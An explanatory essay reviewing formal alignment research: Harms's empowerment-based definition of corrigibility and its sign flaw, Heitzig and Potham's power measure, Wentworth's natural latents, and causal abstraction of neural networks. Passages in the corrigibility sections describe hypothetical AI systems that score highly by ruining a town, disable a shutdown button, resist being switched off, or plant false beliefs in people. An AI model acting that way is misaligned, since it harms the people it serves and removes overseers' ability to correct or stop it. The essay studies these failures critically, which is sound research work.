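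His example is Queen Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her clumsy servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. The food she gets has an average rating of 44.5. If her orders were based on random values, the average would be 13.3, so her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants always follow her orders, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her favourite from her face, her power falls to 0, even though she gets pizza every time.

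Harms fixed Q in advance, giving more weight to simpler values, instead of basing it on the AI's beliefs about what people want. Otherwise an AI could raise the score by changing people's likely values, for instance by making those values more random.

Even with a fixed Q, an AI that could give someone more power by brainwashing them would do so. Harms therefore multiplied the gain in power, compared with an AI that does nothing, by a similarity factor between 0 and 1. The factor falls as people's values move further from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He called this version obviously inadequate. It discourages an AI from talking to people about the history of philosophy, and also from protecting them against manipulation by others.

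### How the formula rewards ruin

Suppose a person wants either a park or a library, with equal probability. They rate the one they want at 1, the other at 0 and the ruin of their town at −10. The AI can tell what the person really wants, hears what they ask for, and can bring about any of the three outcomes. An obedient AI builds whatever the person asks for. A ruinous AI ruins the town if the person asks for what they really want, and otherwise builds what they ask for. The table gives the first term minus the baseline in each case.

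| Values used for judging | Person's real values | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Park | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Park | Library | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Library | Park | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Library | Library | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The ruinous AI scores eleven times as high as the obedient one. In real use, people generally ask for what they want, so the ruinous AI ruins the town.

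When the judging values and the real values are the same, the two terms describe the same event and cancel, whatever the AI does. When they differ, the first term describes a person who asks for something they don't want, and the baseline describes a person who asks for what they do want. The AI's behaviour towards sincere people therefore affects the score only through the baseline, which is subtracted. So the AI can raise its score by making sincere people's world as bad as possible by the standards of people with other values, for example by producing an outcome that nearly everyone would hate.

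The worse the ruin, the higher the ruinous AI scores. If ruin is rated −1,000, that AI scores 500.5, and it scores higher than the obedient one whenever ruin is rated below 0. Harms had assumed that all values share a bounded scale, which caps the ruinous AI's score but doesn't change which AI scores higher. The similarity factor doesn't help either, because the ruinous AI doesn't change people's values.

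Harms had expected the formula to produce obedience. He reasoned that in the baseline the AI has no information about v, so it couldn't make things bad for v in particular. He also reasoned that disobeying requests would lower the first term. But the AI doesn't need to know v if it can find an outcome that is terrible by most values. It can also avoid the loss in the first term by checking whether the request matches the person's real values. In 2024 Harms had allowed the AI full knowledge of those values, but argued that its response would depend only on what the person did.

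### How the flaw went unnoticed

A reader had earlier challenged the formula in the comments, asking why the AI wouldn't manipulate people's requests while leaving their values alone. For example, if pizza is the easiest thing to provide, the AI could make everyone order pizza. Harms replied that if people order pizza whatever their values are, the formula's two terms are identical, so the people have zero power. The reader agreed that the single-request version, where the fatal flaw was later found, looked fine, and went on to ask about longer interactions.

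Harms found the flaw while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. He wrote that no other researcher who had read his work seemed to have noticed it. He added that few people had examined the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no colleague at his institute had vetted it seriously.

The queen and pizza examples each calculate the score of a fixed pattern of behaviour. They test the formula's fit, and it does well. To find the flaw, someone had to ask which behaviour scores highest. In the park and library example, the AI can face four combinations of real values and request, and it chooses one of three outcomes for each, so there are only 3⁴ = 81 possible policies. A short program could score them all, and the ruinous policy would score highest. This kind of search is a first test of robustness that takes little computation, and it suits any definition that an AI might be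 trained to maximize.

Harms concluded that people should be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values. In 2024 he had already written that he wasn't sure how much to worry about the second term and that it probably needed more thought. He had also warned that putting such a formula at the centre of training for a highly capable AI would be a grave mistake.

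### Two repairs and a third

The obvious repair is to delete the baseline, which gives the obedient AI a score of 1 and the ruinous one −4.5. But the formula then no longer measures power. An AI that makes everyone ask for a park now scores 0.5 instead of 0, because half of all people want one anyway. Harms was more worried about vague requests. If a request doesn't reveal what the person wants, the AI does best by serving the values most common under Q. An AI with more resources and influence could serve most values better, so it might accumulate power until the person made their wishes clear, though it would still have a reason to help them do that.

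Harms's other repair keeps the baseline but adds a third random set of values. The request in the baseline still comes from v′, but the person's real values are now the third set, so values and request differ as often in the baseline as in the first term. The ruinous AI scores 0.25, less than the obedient AI's 0.5. Harms rejected this version because it is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and doesn't seem to capture the ordinary idea of power.

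The minus sign can still create a bad incentive in this version. Suppose there is a way to build the park that people who want a library would rate at −10, and a way to build the library that people who want a park would also rate at −10. An AI that fulfils every request in the way the other group hates most scores 5.5, while one that simply obeys still scores 0.5. The original formula creates the same incentive, which is what worried Harms in 2024.

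A reader later suggested subtracting only half of the baseline. This works with two sets of values, because the obedient AI scores 0.75 and the ruinous one 0.5. But with a third equally likely group, who want a swimming pool, the obedient AI scores 0.83 and the ruinous one 2.33. With more groups, a random request matches the person's real values less often, so ruin reduces the first term less. Harms decided to discard the formula and keep it only as a warning.

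### Whether the idea failed too

A wrong sign in a formula doesn't refute the idea that corrigibility is a kind of empowerment. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) had proposed AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. Harms still considers corrigibility a promising target, though he has become more pessimistic about reaching it by trial and error.

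Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, provide a useful comparison because their measure of power doesn't subtract a baseline. For each goal a person might have, they calculate the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would achieve it if they pursued it. They then raise each result to an exponent greater than 1 (they suggest squaring), add the results over all possible goals, and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power. Someone who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0 bits if only one of their possible goals includes that outcome. The robot has no beliefs about what people actually want, and the calculation always assumes that people pursue the goal in question, so the trick of checking for a mismatch isn't available.

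Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from axioms and prove that a robot guided by it would often behave in ways people associate with corrigibility. In one example, a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces their discounted chance of getting what they want by 1%. That chance is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore tends to ask once and then obey.

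However, they also prove that in a simple model, under most settings, the robot will disable a button that would destroy it. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people are too likely to use either button or would lose too much power without the robot's help. People lose that help only temporarily if the robot is paused, but permanently if it is destroyed. They also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. Both behaviours conflict with the informal criteria from 2015, which require a system to tolerate shutdown and not to deceive its programmers.

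Harms had met the first problem when he extended his own measure to many time steps. He found that a system might refuse to shut down, because shutting down would deprive people of a powerful helper later on. The measure treats people's future values as random, so even strong evidence that they would still want the system off wouldn't change the system's decision. He suggested giving much more weight to the present moment. Being able to switch a machine off is a form of power, but using that ability can reduce the power people have afterwards. An AI that maximizes human power over time may therefore resist being shut down, even if its formula contains no sign error. This counts against defining corrigibility as empowerment, at least without a rule that lets people give up power.

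Heitzig and Potham don't recommend fully maximizing their measure either, because they expect it to miss some important aspects of power. Their robot is more likely to take actions with higher scores, but it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one.

### A natural concept or a formula

Harms thinks finding a simple, natural concept matters more than writing down an exact measure, because a measure can keep people from noticing similar but better concepts. He also thought his formula would take too much computation to use at scale, so developers would have had to train a system on an approximation. He would rather train it to imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, since he trusts people to notice subtle faults in a concrete case more than he trusts an equation. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he called for experiments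 and said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

Two readers saw problems with the plan to rely on examples. One cited the researchers behind the 2015 criteria. They argued that someone who knows a few sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9, but not what addition is in general, will struggle to choose examples that teach it or to test whether a student has learned it. The other reader asked how anyone could collect examples of non-manipulation without first settling what manipulation is. Harms himself would start with uncontroversial examples from a narrow range of tasks and train the system to stay passive elsewhere.

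Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, doubts that the natural concept exists. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that everyday ideas of empowerment and manipulation rest on a false picture of free will, in which people's desires cause their actions but have no causes themselves. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. But all desires have causes, including upbringing, hunger and conversations with friends. A highly capable AI would know those causes in detail, so the line between giving advice and manipulating someone might stop constraining it. Byrnes reviews several attempts to draw that line formally, including Harms's similarity factor, and finds none that would solve his problem.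 He guesses that these concepts have no True Name in Wentworth's sense, or none useful for alignment.

Harms replied that much of the ordinary picture can be rescued. In control theory, a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal towards zero, and this definition doesn't require an uncaused will. Another commenter pointed out that we can describe a manipulative lie without mentioning free will, as a falsehood that predictably leads someone to serve the liar's preferences instead of their own. Wentworth argued, more speculatively, that some natural form of non-manipulation may have to exist inside any general intelligence, because such a system probably solves problems by splitting them into parts, and the processes working on those parts must not hijack one another. He admitted that this argument doesn't indicate what that form is.

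An explication may replace a confused everyday concept with a better one nearby, so the flawed picture of free will is not decisive. Byrnes accepts that this has worked in physics, and his case depends more on the failure of the attempts he reviews. Harms's formula for power also doesn't assume that values are uncaused, only that they influence actions. The difficulty is in his similarity factor, which has to separate acceptable changes to a person's values from unacceptable ones. Harms says an AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, because this changes their plan and not what they ultimately care about. He says the factor would forbid the AI to change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about the animals' suffering. But some of those stories might be true, and the person might later be glad to have heard them.

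## Defining abstraction: natural latents

Harms believes that corrigibility is a natural concept and Byrnes doubts it, but neither has a formal test of what makes a concept natural. John Wentworth, who proposed the True Name standard, has been looking for one since about 2020. He is trying to define abstraction, which he describes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* as summarizing whatever information from some part of the world is relevant "far away". For example, someone debugging a program can ignore the electrons in the chip and think about logical operations.

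The hypothesis is that most human concepts work this way and that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, an advanced AI system would probably have a concept of a tree that people could recognize, and developers could look inside the system for the concepts they care about. If not, developers would have to specify those concepts for a system that represents the world differently.

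### From distance to redundancy

Wentworth's first formalization was the Telephone Theorem of 2021, named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the first variable in a chain describes a gear, and each later variable depends only on the one before it. Information about the gear cannot increase along the chain, so it approaches a limit. The information that remains in the limit passes from each variable to the next without loss, and Wentworth identified abstractions with this information.

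The result depends on which chain through the world someone chooses, and it applies only at infinite distance. A gear's rotation speed is a useful abstraction for someone nearby, but noise destroys information about that speed long before it could reach another galaxy.

Wentworth's next version needed no chain and identified abstractions with redundant information, meaning information that many separate parts of a system contain. For example, any small patch of the gear shows how fast the whole gear turns. *What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?* isolates such information by resampling, with a collection of genomes as its example. The procedure discards one genome at random, draws a replacement from the distribution given the others, and repeats this many times. DNA that all the genomes share survives, while the peculiarities of any single genome disappear.

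Resampling was also awkward because it involves an endless series of replacements and gives no simple rule for information that is only almost redundant. Wentworth had considered defining an abstraction as the smallest variable that makes the parts of a system independent. *Natural Latents: The Math* turned independence and redundancy into two conditions on a single variable. According to that post, the new framework handles approximation well, unlike earlier versions.

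### The two conditions

A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, such as a disease that explains a patient's symptoms. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural over two parts of a system if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to determine the latent.

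The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. We get nearly the same temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas. Once we know the temperature, learning the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

Mediation requires a latent to contain enough information to explain everything the parts have in common, while redundancy rules out any information that only one part reveals. A latent that meets both conditions exactly is the smallest one that satisfies mediation and the largest one that satisfies redundancy, so any two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information.

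Exact natural latents exist only when the parts share some quantity perfectly and are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate, so they measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information left between the parts once we know the latent. The redundancy error is the entropy left in the latent once we have seen one part.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

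Suppose a coin has an unknown bias (its probability of landing heads), and all biases are equally likely beforehand. We flip it 2,000 times and treat the first and second 1,000 flips as the two parts. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. For a roughly fair coin, the standard error of an estimate from either half is √(0.25/1000), or about 0.016. The two halves therefore give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

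With ten flips, each half has only five, so the standard error of each half's estimate of the bias is 0.22. One estimate could easily be 0.8 and the other 0.4, so neither half is enough to recover the bias.

We can't learn the bias to infinitely many decimal places from 2,000 flips, or from any finite number, so the exact bias has an infinite redundancy error in bits. Rounding the bias makes this error finite but weakens mediation, because each half still contains information about the digits we rounded away. The table gives approximate errors in bits when we record the number of heads in each half.

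| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, first half | Redundancy error, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Which tenth of the range the bias is in | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Whether the bias is above one half | 2.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Number of heads in the first half | 0 | 0 | 6.09 |
| A constant | 3.88 | 0 | 0 |

In the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem*, one participant proposed that a latent like the third is natural for a similar coin. This latent is whether the coin's bias is above or below one half. Either half of the flips nearly always reveals it, but the latent explains only about a quarter of what the two halves have in common.

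The last two rows use constructions from *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that work for any two variables: a latent can copy one part or be a constant. There is therefore always a latent with errors no larger than the mutual information between the parts, or than the entropy of either part given the other. Claiming that an approximate natural latent exists is vacuous unless its errors are well below these limits. The latent with ten bands passes this check, since its three errors add up to about 1.6 bits, compared with 3.9 for the constant.

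With 100 times as many flips and bands a tenth as wide, all three errors stay about the same. But the two halves share about 7.2 bits instead of 3.9, so the errors are smaller relative to the information shared.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell use the definition to answer a question about two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can in principle work out hers? They make three assumptions:

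- Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- They assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in those parts.
- Alice's latent and Bob's latent each satisfy mediation.

The main theorem states that Alice has this guarantee, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, each part determines it, so it belongs to what the parts have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob could use the first part as his latent, because the parts are independent once we know one of them, so the first part must determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally use the second part, so that must determine it too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

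Small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the conclusion. If Bob's mediation error is at most m and Alice's redundancy errors are at most r, then Bob's latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In the paper's example, someone records whether the first 1,000 flips of a coin were mostly heads. The second 1,000 flips leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, so the theorem implies that the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits, and the actual figure is about 0.04. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, written by a reader of the paper, proves this part again using the algebra of entropies instead of the paper's diagrams.

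Wentworth and Lorell had found earlier that the theorem is not robust to small disagreements between Alice and Bob. Suppose there are two files of a million random bits. Alice thinks they are identical, apart from a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that they are unrelated, and Bob is sure they are unrelated. The KL divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's is only 50 bits, though in the other direction it is about a million. Alice's natural latent is the entire content of a file, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the files have nothing in common. The latents differ by a million bits, and with longer files they would differ by more while the smaller divergence stayed at 50 bits.

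### The 2023 review

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work on abstraction in 2023, before he published the definition of natural latents. They broke the work into nine claims and asked how far the mathematics supported each one. They also wrote the first full proofs of two results that Wentworth had only sketched. One is the Telephone Theorem. The other is roughly that if a short summary captures all the relevant information in a large, loosely connected system, then most of the system follows a simple type of probability distribution. Wentworth had hoped to apply this second result to abstractions, but he told the reviewers that his proof of the connection between the two was wrong and that the connection was 80% likely to be false.

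The reviewers found some support for the claim that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. Two other plausible definitions, information at a distance and the smallest mediating variable, seemed to lead to variables contained in the redundant information, though the arguments were informal. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that these summaries are short, but the theorems didn't show this. The reviewers believed it was true in our universe, but because of everyday examples rather than the theorems. They also warned against treating the theorems as significant evidence for most of the other claims, including that different minds learn the same abstractions.

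Wentworth accepted much of this. He said he had been overexcited about the short summaries because he had assumed from physics that the information surviving over long distances would amount to only a few quantities. He also agreed that results about infinite limits were inadequate. The 2025 theorem applies to finite systems.

He also agreed that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract, a criticism the 2025 theorem doesn't answer. Suppose Bob's latent is an encrypted version of Alice's, produced by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Both latents are natural and each determines the other, so they are translatable under the theorem, even though nobody could in practice recover Alice's latent from Bob's. Developers who hope to find human concepts inside an AI system need a translation they can carry out.

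The reviewers also objected that the definitions depend on how someone divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position reveals which side, so this information is redundant. But physicists can equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance vector between them. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical influences travel locally, which strongly favours variables that describe small regions of space. Jenner was not convinced, since the centre of mass is also a reasonable variable. The 2025 paper avoids the dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the variables.

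Finally, the reviewers wanted more precise statements and proofs. Wentworth answered that formal detail is worth adding only once a researcher has found the right formalism, and that academics often add it to make their work look defensible. The reviewers thought that more precision would help him reach true results faster.

### The resampling error of 2025

Wentworth and Lorell used two versions of the redundancy condition. The deterministic version, given above, requires each part to determine the latent. The stochastic version requires only that each part reveal as much about the latent as both parts together. The exact bias of the coin does far better on the stochastic version, because after the first 1,000 flips, the second 1,000 add only half a bit of information about it. (With ten flips, the second half adds 0.37 bits, which is less in absolute terms but a much larger share of the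 total.)

They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. They offered a bounty for a proof, then published their own in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected it to let them largely abandon the stochastic version. The proof relied on a result from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). If a latent is approximately redundant, we can replace it with a new one drawn at random using only the second part. The new latent depends on the first part only through the second, so it meets one half of the stochastic condition exactly. According to the paper, its error on the other half is at most a fixed multiple of the original errors.

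A fire alarm shows how this can fail. Suppose a fire always sets off the alarm and happens on one day in a million, and there is a false alarm on one other day in a million. The first part and the latent are both whether there is a fire, and the second part is whether the alarm rings. The first part therefore reveals the latent completely. The second leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on each of the two days when the alarm rings, for an error of 2 bits per million days.

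We now resample the latent from the alarm alone, by tossing a coin whenever it rings and recording "fire" for heads. On the day of the false alarm, the new latent has a 50% chance of being "fire", which would greatly surprise someone who knew only that there was no fire. The error is now about 10.2 bits per million days, five times the original. If fires and false alarms each happen on one day in a trillion, resampling multiplies the error by ten, and if they are rarer still, the multiple can be as large as we like.

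Jeremy Gillen, a researcher outside the project, had commented under the original post that part of the proof felt like magic and made him suspicious. In October 2025 he and Alfred Harwood found the mistake while working through the proof for a Dovetail project. The proof replaced KL divergence with a simpler formula that is accurate only when the two distributions give each outcome nearly the same probability, and the construction didn't ensure this. In their counterexample, the error increased more than tenfold, and other counterexamples soon followed in which the increase had no upper limit.

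Both sides had already seen numerical violations of the result and blamed rounding errors. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he began to doubt the theorem. After checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory.

About two weeks later, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version that measures error by Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. After resampling, the mediation error and both redundancy errors are at most five times the sum of the original three. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages two distributions and measures how far each is from that average. It never exceeds 1 bit, however rare an outcome is. In the fire alarm example, the original error by this measure is about 0.62 bits per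 million days and the new one is about 0.56.

Lorell was not sure that Jensen–Shannon divergence is the right measure, and hoped to find a firmer justification for choosing one. A commenter pointed out that KL divergence has a clear meaning, since it measures how much worse you predict or compress data when you use the wrong distribution. Minds under pressure to predict well would try to keep this divergence low, which is part of the reason to expect them to arrive at the same latents.

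The mistake didn't affect the main theorem of the 2025 paper, which concerns deterministic latents and doesn't use resampling. But it invalidated the argument that researchers lose little by ignoring stochastic latents. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for the best latents of each kind in several families of distributions, and the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than twice the total error of the best stochastic one. This suggested the conjecture was true even though its proof had failed. The original post now has a notice that one step was invalid and a link to a new proof from August 2026.

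### Trees, dogs and the number three

The definition does well on simple physical quantities such as temperature. It also rejects some bad summaries, such as whether the total number of heads in 20 fair coin flips is odd. Neither half of the flips reveals the answer. Learning the answer also makes the halves dependent, because knowing whether one half has an odd number of heads then tells you whether the other does.

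Everyday concepts such as "tree" are harder to test. Wentworth treats such a concept as a summary of what its instances have in common, which would make it a natural latent between individual trees. But a single tree doesn't reveal the general properties of trees. A sapling, for example, doesn't show how tall trees grow. The parts therefore have to be large groups, such as two forests, just as the coin example needed halves of 1,000 flips rather than single flips.

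Two forests may also share more than the general properties of trees. If both consist of oaks and have just been through the same drought, they are still not independent given those general properties. A natural latent between them would have to include the drought and the facts about oaks. "Tree" comes close to being a natural latent only if someone chooses forests that have little else in common.

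A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* similarly objected that it is circular to assume that dogs are a kind of thing and work backwards. Thermodynamics, in contrast, started from the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy. The definition can describe a concept's content once we have its instances, but we already need much of the concept to find them.

Another reader asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, but none of them alone shows that there are three. Comparing many groups of three might help, though the objects in them can be completely unrelated. The 2023 reviewers warned that many concepts in alignment, such as agency, seem more like mathematical concepts than like trees. So a definition that worked perfectly for physical objects might still not settle whether corrigibility is a natural concept.

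### From theorems to measurements

Others have used the definition in proofs. For example, Harwood proved limits on the errors, which help show whether an approximate natural latent is informative. Empirical testing has been slower. Wentworth began the theory partly to make such tests possible, but the 2023 reviewers pointed out that no major ones had followed in almost two years. He replied that he had run simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits, using the older idea of information at a distance.

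The 2025 paper cites evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this similarity, but the similarity doesn't show that the represented variables satisfy mediation and redundancy. The paper's only numerical example is the coin. In their August 2025 post, Wentworth and Lorell suggested searching real data for three variables such that each makes the other two independent. Each of the three then meets the stochastic conditions with respect to the other two. To apply this inside a network, researchers would also need to show that a variable describes what the network computes, which is the question causal abstraction addresses.

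Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten people working full-time, and its list of results includes a rival theory, condensation, by Sam Eisenstat. Condensation judges a set of latents by how efficiently they encode the observed variables, and gives conditions under which two agents will use the same latents. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*, from March 2026, set out to make the first mathematical comparison of the two theories. By November 2026 Harwood was writing a detailed guide to condensation, *Condensation*, because several people had told him they found Eisenstat's paper hard to read.

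## Defining when a simple model describes a neural network: causal abstraction

Researchers often claim that a neural network follows a simple procedure, for example that the Sokoban network plans by extending routes. Causal abstraction is the main attempt to define when a high-level description like this is true of a detailed system.

A high-level description can fail even when its variables are easy to measure. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, gives the example of total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which have different effects. Suppose for simplicity that the risk is LDL minus HDL. A patient with 3 units of LDL and 1 of HDL has the same total as a patient with 1 and 3, but their risks are 2 and −2. The effect of setting the total to 4 can't be predicted without knowing how much would be LDL and how much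 HDL.

### Definitions tightened by counterexamples

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses two maps to compare a low-level causal model with a high-level one. One map translates each low-level state into a high-level state. The other translates each intervention that the low-level model allows into a high-level intervention. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level one if intervening in the low-level model and translating the result always gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the high-level model.

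Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this definition is too permissive, because two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. For example, one model could describe the tides and the other a chess game. If no interventions are allowed and one set of background conditions is certain in each model, then each has only one possible state. Mapping every state of the tidal model to the one possible state of the chess model makes the chess model an exact transformation of the tidal model, and the reverse mapping works too. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a less extreme case, in which a high-level model remains an exact transformation after losing the causal link between two of its variables.

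Beckers and Halpern's first repair, a *uniform transformation*, requires the match to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level background conditions. This rules out, for example, matching a lamp that follows its switch with a lamp that is always lit, because the two agree only when the switch is certain to be on. It doesn't rule out Beckers and Halpern's own example of unrelated models, although they write that it does. Every tidal state in that example translates into the same chess state, so the match holds whatever the probabilities of the tides are.

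Their next counterexample amounts to two models of a pair of lamps. In the first model, the second lamp copies the first, and in the second model, the lamps are independent. The only interventions allowed in the first model set the first lamp, and the only ones allowed in the second model set both lamps to the same state. If we pair these interventions, the two lamps always end up matching in both models, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though one lamp affects the other in only one of them.

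To exclude this, a *τ-abstraction* doesn't let us choose how to pair interventions. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ (tau), the map between states, translates the states still possible after the low-level intervention into exactly those still possible after the high-level one. Setting the first lamp must then correspond to setting only the first lamp, which exposes the disagreement. The map must also reach every high-level state, which excludes the tides and the chess game because the high-level model can no longer contain detail that the low-level one lacks.

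A *strong* abstraction takes all possible interventions into account, not just a chosen list. This excludes some descriptions that people find good. For example, an object's mass m, speed v and height h determine its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Doubling the mass while speed and height stay the same doubles both energies. But fixing the mass alone still leaves every combination of energies possible, so the τ-abstraction rule counts it as no intervention on the energies. Energy is therefore not a strong abstraction of mass, speed and height. Beckers and Halpern still call it a sensible abstraction if the only interventions set all three quantities at once, and they keep the weaker definition for such cases.

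Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition, *constructive* abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables. For example, an election model might replace 99 voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and conjectured that every strong abstraction that meets a few technical conditions is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive. These refute the conjecture unless they fail the technical conditions.

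*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) argues that the criticism of exact transformations doesn't apply to its own version, where the match between interventions can't depend on a convenient choice of probabilities. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls exact transformations "arguably too flexible" and builds on τ-abstraction instead.

### Swapping internal states between inputs

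A neural network is a causal model, since each neuron's value depends on the values of earlier neurons. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied constructive abstraction to networks, with a simple algorithm as the high-level model. Researchers test whether the algorithm describes the network with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the values of the neurons that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on another input, the base, replace those neurons' values with the recorded ones, and finish the run. The output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap.

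Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, the algorithm's intermediate sums are 3 and 9, so replacing the base's sum with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12. A network that adds the last two numbers first has an intermediate sum of 14 for the source, so the same swap gives 1 + 14 = 15. The swap therefore distinguishes two networks that ordinary testing cannot, since both add correctly on every input.

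One swap can succeed by luck. For example, with (4, 5, 6) as the source, both networks output 12. With random digits from 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7% of pairs. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the share of correct outputs, called interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define abstraction as a match on every pair of inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use the accuracy to measure how close a network comes to meeting this definition.

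Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so a later method, distributed alignment search, swaps parts of a transformed layer rather than the neurons themselves. It applies a reversible function, called the alignment map, to the layer's values, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and then reverses the function. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues originally used only rotations, which turn the axes without bending or stretching them.

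Even if we allow only rotations, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. Suppose a third network copies its three inputs into one layer and then adds them all in a single step. We can rotate the axes so that one coordinate tracks the sum of the first two numbers and another tracks their difference. Swapping only the sum changes the layer from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as the first algorithm predicts. A different rotation isolates the sum of the last two numbers and gives 15, as the second algorithm predicts. The network passes both tests perfectly, though it never computes either intermediate sum.

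The definition does well on usability. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, and credits distributed alignment search with making interchange interventions practical on large language models. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by whether the network's internal states on them can replace one another, and trains a classifier to predict where an algorithm describes the network. In a toy logic task, repeating this procedure helped improve the algorithm.

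### The 2025 vacuity result

Distributed alignment search optimizes a map to pass the test, so any loophole in the test is something it may find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the loophole is very large if the map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

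- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in a suitable layer, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right output for every input.

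Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable, and they prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the second. (The proof treats the numbers inside the network as infinitely precise.)

The proof constructs a map that assigns each state a unique code and puts this code in every coordinate. Because every input produces a different state, each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source input and the others identify the base input. No ordinary run produces this combination, so it can be mapped back to any unused state of the network, and the proof uses one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Unused states never run out, because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many states.

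In the addition example, the map would contain an entry sending the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9) to a state that makes the network output 12. The map would do the addition, and the network would only convert the result into an output. Shah's utility function for an arbitrary policy was similarly vacuous because it already contained every action.

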